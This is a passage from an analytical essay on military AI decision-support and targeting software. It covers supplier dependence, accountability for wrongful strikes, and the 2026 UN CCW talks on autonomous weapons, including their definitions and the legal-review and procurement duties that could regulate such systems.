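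This is weak evidence of dependence on a single supplier. Users can download TensorFlow and alter it without sending any data back to Google. After more than 4,000 employees protested, Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract, and the American military carried on and built its own platforms.

Hoijtink and van der Kist make the stronger argument about dependence, based on the business models of Anduril and Palantir. Palantir sends engineers to work alongside its military customers and adapt the software to their needs. Anduril makes hardware, or buys companies that do, partly to get its software into the Department of Defense. Hoijtink and van der Kist fear that states will struggle to hold the companies to rules on responsible AI if armies cannot afford to leave such a system. Their study relies largely on what the companies say about themselves, and they caution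 readers not to mistake promotion for how armies actually use the products.

Procurement offices can reduce the risk. RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* recommends more open architectures, whose common interfaces let an army connect equipment and applications from a wider range of sources. Anduril advertises Lattice as open, so a buyer would need to ask what Anduril means by "open". An army might be able to connect any drone it likes but not to inspect the targeting model or refuse an update. The supplier would then still make some of the choices that determine what an operator sees.

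Hoijtink has continued this work in 2026. The University of Antwerp lists an article in the journal *Science as Culture* on the "tech oligarchy" and its military ties, and a piece in the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* whose title describes war as a digital service.

### Who answers for a mistake?

The truck-finding tool could draw a box around a farmer's pickup, and the operator could approve a strike that kills the farmer. This could happen even if the labellers followed their instructions, the supplier delivered the accuracy the contract required, the procurement office bought a product that had passed its tests, and the commander used it as the manual allowed. The operator would have trusted a tool that all these people had approved.

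Gould and colleagues expect the kind of informal cooperation they found at LIMC to spread responsibility further and weaken accountability. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch similarly asks states to acknowledge that licences, contracts and private developers, as well as technical design, create new problems of accountability. In its account of SPEAR, Utrecht University adds that people who profit from a system find it harder to feel responsible for the harm it does.

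Hoijtink also published "Tracing algorithmic harm: from innovation to deployment and impact on civilians" in *Critical Studies on Security* in 2026. The subtitle closely matches the wording of her research project with Gould on Ukraine and Gaza. As part of that project, they plan a virtual-reality experience and what they call a "think tool" to show the public who is responsible for what at each stage.

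Bruun and Goussac stress that international humanitarian law applies primarily to states, which cannot pass their obligations on to a supplier. The army in the example therefore remains answerable for the farmer's death, however many companies contributed to it. It is harder to determine which individual was at fault. It would help if contracts required suppliers to disclose how they had tested the tool and who had chosen the threshold. Bruun and Goussac suggest contractual duties to disclose legally relevant information, and they also want states to test suppliers' claims independently.

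### How much does design decide?

Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* puts more weight than Hoijtink does on how systems are used. It argues that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal legal review, and that the problem is less their design than how the Israeli military used them. But it also says that their capacity to produce vast numbers of targets makes it harder to comply with the law. That capacity is a product of design, so the paper disagrees with Hoijtink less than it first appears to.

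Design can protect an operator's judgement as well as weaken it. The makers of the truck-finding tool could have it show the original video by default, limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour, or block approvals near a hospital. Bruun and Goussac accept that such limits can help, but warn that armies may still break the law with a well-designed system if they use it in conditions it was not built for, or give it to people who don't understand it.

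The evidence for Hoijtink's broader claim is also uneven. Public documents are better evidence of what armies and companies intend than of what their systems do. One British general predicted that military operations would become "the ultimate laboratories for innovation", but that does not show how any unit behaves. Hoijtink acknowledges that secrecy and constant change make it extremely difficult to map the prototypes already in use. The LIMC emails are much better evidence because they were not written for the public, but they concern a centre that selected no targets. To show that engineers decide who gets killed, someone would have to trace a particular choice, such as a threshold, from the supplier's office to a strike.

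Her criticism of experiments also needs qualifying, because trials in realistic conditions can make a system safer. Maven's developers learned about the burqas from using the algorithm in Afghanistan, and the general in charge said it performed better as they retrained it on what they found there. Some lawyers and policy researchers want such checks to be routine. Jonathan Kwik proposes repeated evaluation in the Asser Institute's *‘Iterative assessment’*. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) identify eight mechanisms that armed forces already have and could use to steer an AI system from before its design until they retire it.

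An army could trial the truck-finding tool on live video without acting on its results. Analysts would work without the tool, and the army would compare the two sets of answers afterwards, so a wrong box would not harm the farmer. If the army uses the boxes to choose targets during the trial, he bears the risk of an experiment he never agreed to, and Hoijtink's objection applies in full.

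## What does her argument mean for the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

In September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on draft rules for autonomous weapons. The draft covers only weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention, so an army could follow every rule and still let an officer spend just 20 seconds approving each target a machine selects, as reportedly happened in Gaza. Hoijtink's criticism is mainly about software that selects targets for human approval, which the draft doesn't cover.

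### What Hoijtink has said about regulation

In the Deadly Design abstract on her University of Antwerp profile, Hoijtink links engineers' influence to the lack of international rules. She gives the arguments for autonomous weapons (greater precision, fewer casualties) and the arguments against them without taking a side.

The dependence on suppliers that Hoijtink and van der Kist describe would remain a problem even if states agreed on rules. They name one framework that this dependence could weaken, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of international summits on military AI. In early 2025, they also wondered whether such frameworks would survive Donald Trump's return to office.

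Neither text calls for a ban or a treaty, or comments on the Geneva talks. Hoijtink's criticism of the human in the loop is consistent with supporting a treaty, but also with thinking that a treaty would not address the real problem, so it would be wrong to attribute either position to her.

### From a consensus text to a failed mandate

The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked the group to write the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the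 work took 30 days of formal meetings over three years and that the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

The draft prohibits some autonomous weapons and sets conditions for the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reviewed the July version in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). That version prohibited weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Other weapons had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and states had to test them in realistic conditions. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed four practical measures for achieving them.

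Some of this changed in the last week. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report understated the progress states had made but was enough to begin negotiations.

The wording on the human role is weaker than campaigners once hoped. The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without the word "meaningful". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record before the group adopted the report that, in its understanding, the references to control and human judgement did not create a new legal standard or require constant direct control of a weapon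 in every phase of use. Other governments accepted the same text hoping that it would lead to a treaty, which Türkiye opposes.

Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025), the international campaign for a treaty, counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, put the number at over 70 by March 2026. Halfway through the November Review Conference, where the parties had to decide what to do next, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

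The UN talks in Geneva broke down on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The Lausanne law professor Andreas Ziegler also reports, in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

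The UN General Assembly offers another route, since it can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and a second in 2024 set up consultations. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution that urged the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation". That resolution sent the matter back to Geneva, where a single state could still block it.

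### Two systems under the definition

The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines the agreed definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition like the Harpy to search an area for enemy radars. The munition selects which radar to hit, and the strike may kill the radar's crew. The definition covers this weapon. In den Bosch stated for the record that a weapon still counts if it selects its own targets within a category. The definition would apparently not cover the munition if the commander had already identified a particular enemy formation and sent it to attack that formation.

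If a program proposes names, an officer approves each one, and a pilot drops the bomb, the definition does not cover the program, because it does not carry out the attack and people intervene at two points. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reached the same conclusion about decision-support systems under an earlier draft.

The final wording may cover somewhat more than earlier drafts, which required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under those drafts the station would not have been part of the weapon. The new text requires only that the parts operate together. In den Bosch said this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it, because in a network of sensors and weapons, different components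 may find, check and attack a target on different days.

The definition also depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If an army connects target-selection software to armed drones and can switch off the approval step, the combined system may count as an autonomous weapon even while officers approve every strike. The definition would therefore make it harder to avoid the rules by adding an approval button, but it would not cover a program that sends its output to a pilot.

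Hoijtink's argument is most relevant to that program. The definition depends heavily on whether a human intervenes, but it sets no minimum for how much that person must know or how much time they must have. The radar-hunting munition would have to meet the draft's conditions on human control, but a program that picks out people in a crowded city would not, as long as somebody approves its suggestions.

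### A treaty on autonomous weapons alone

This gap is not a good reason to reject a narrow treaty. Once a munition has lost contact with its operator, the operator cannot review the strike if a school bus stops beside the radar, and better rules for software in a command centre would not help. The ICRC wants a treaty to add two restrictions that the July draft lacked. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be full of civilians by the time a weapon finds it.

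Even with both additions, the treaty would prohibit a drone that finds and attacks people by itself, but not a program that lists 37,000 people as targets for officers to approve.

SIPRI's researchers explain why negotiators might accept leaving decision support out of the talks. States needed years to reach even a working definition, and adding decision support could take them "back to square one". The CCW is also one of the few places where the major military powers still discuss arms control, and a treaty without them would have limited effect.

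The events of 2026 only partly support this reasoning. A narrow scope probably helped the experts agree on a text in September, but it did not produce a mandate for a treaty in November. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law was sufficient, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. A government with that view would object to a treaty of any scope. Leaving out decision support therefore helped less than its defenders hoped, though it may also have done less harm than its critics fear.

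### Rules that include decision support

A wider agreement could set conditions for human approval itself. In *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), researchers at the German Bundestag list possible criteria for human control of autonomous weapons. These include whether the person has information about the system and understands it, can predict what it will do, and can intervene effectively. The criteria would also suit decision-support software, where an officer who sees only a name and a score would fail the first.

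Such a rule would be difficult to draft because armies plan attacks with maps, databases and search tools, which states are unlikely to want a treaty to regulate. Negotiators could limit the rule to software that suggests people or places to attack. Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance, but the software could record how long an officer spent on each target and which files the officer opened. Military lawyers could then check those records against the army's directives.

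A more basic objection is that the law already covers the officer. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. Listening for a male voice hardly meets the duty if the recordings are available and there is time to play them. The duty also applies to the commanders who set the pace, so they cannot use a shortage of time they created as an excuse.

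This objection is strong, and it means the main problem in a case like Gaza may be enforcement. But what is feasible for an officer depends partly on the equipment. If the software cannot display the evidence behind a name, the officer can truthfully say that checking it was impossible. A rule requiring armies to make the evidence available would remove that defence, whereas the existing duty leaves lawyers to argue about it after the strike.

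REAIM has no power to make law, but it may suit the development of such rules because it covers military AI in general, not only weapons. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. The General Assembly has also taken up responsible military AI, in a separate resolution on which China abstained in committee in 2024. Both forums could set expectations about decision support before states are willing to accept obligations.

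### Duties before a system enters service

States can also act before any officer sees a target. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties that are developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. This legal review comes early enough to change a design or stop a purchase.

It is less clear that targeting software counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Sari points out that the new definition of an autonomous weapon might bring software into the review just because it *may* supply such a weapon with targets, and that nobody knows whether the negotiators intended this. That reading would not cover software that supplies targets only to pilots. A government could settle the question for its own forces by ordering a review of anything that nominates targets.

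The review would also have to examine how the system would be used. Perry World House's point that Lavender could in principle pass a formal review shows why. Reviewers who tested only the program's accuracy would miss the threshold, the number of names per day and the time allowed for each. They would need to approve the system for stated conditions and review it again when those conditions changed.

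Software updates create a similar need. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, written for a Dutch security think tank, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) call for continuous legal review of systems that have changed materially. They also find that the Geneva draft places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous weapons. Türkiye went further in the companies' favour, stating that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. A buyer who wants to inspect them would have to include the right to do so in the contract.

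Much of Hoijtink's argument could therefore take effect through procurement. At a side event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, SIPRI described procurement as the phase in which armies carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. Without needing Russia's consent, an army could refuse to buy a targeting program unless it displays the underlying intelligence and records each approval.

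But an army would need some bargaining power over the supplier, and Hoijtink and van der Kist fear armies will lose it. Most reviews are also secret, and an army that reviews its own purchases may be inclined to approve what its commanders want. A treaty could make reviews more demanding and require states to share their methods, so these duties would work better alongside international rules than in place of them.

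### Who should be in control?

Little of this would surprise the more careful advocates of meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini already ask for training and for systems that operators can understand. The ICRC calls the draft's testing and reliability requirements essential to making human control meaningful. Hoijtink's argument gives these advocates a reason to extend their idea of control to software that the Geneva definition leaves out.

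Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist whose warning about precise weapons Hoijtink cites, proposes the larger change of widening control from the operator to democratic governance. Citizens and their representatives would then have a say in whether an army should have such a system at all, even if it did not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Hoijtink has similar plans. Her project with Gould on Ukraine and Gaza aims to increase democratic oversight, and she promises recommendations for parliamentarians, NATO and industry from another project.

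Journalists and members of parliament helped to stop the Dutch data centre LIMC, which is a modest example of democratic control at home. But LIMC collected data about Dutch residents, who could complain to their own government. People in Gaza have no vote in Israel, and a parliament may well approve a system that endangers only foreigners. Democratic control at home would protect them only if voters cared what happened to them. International talks at least let other governments object on their behalf, even when one state can prevent the objection from becoming law, as in November.
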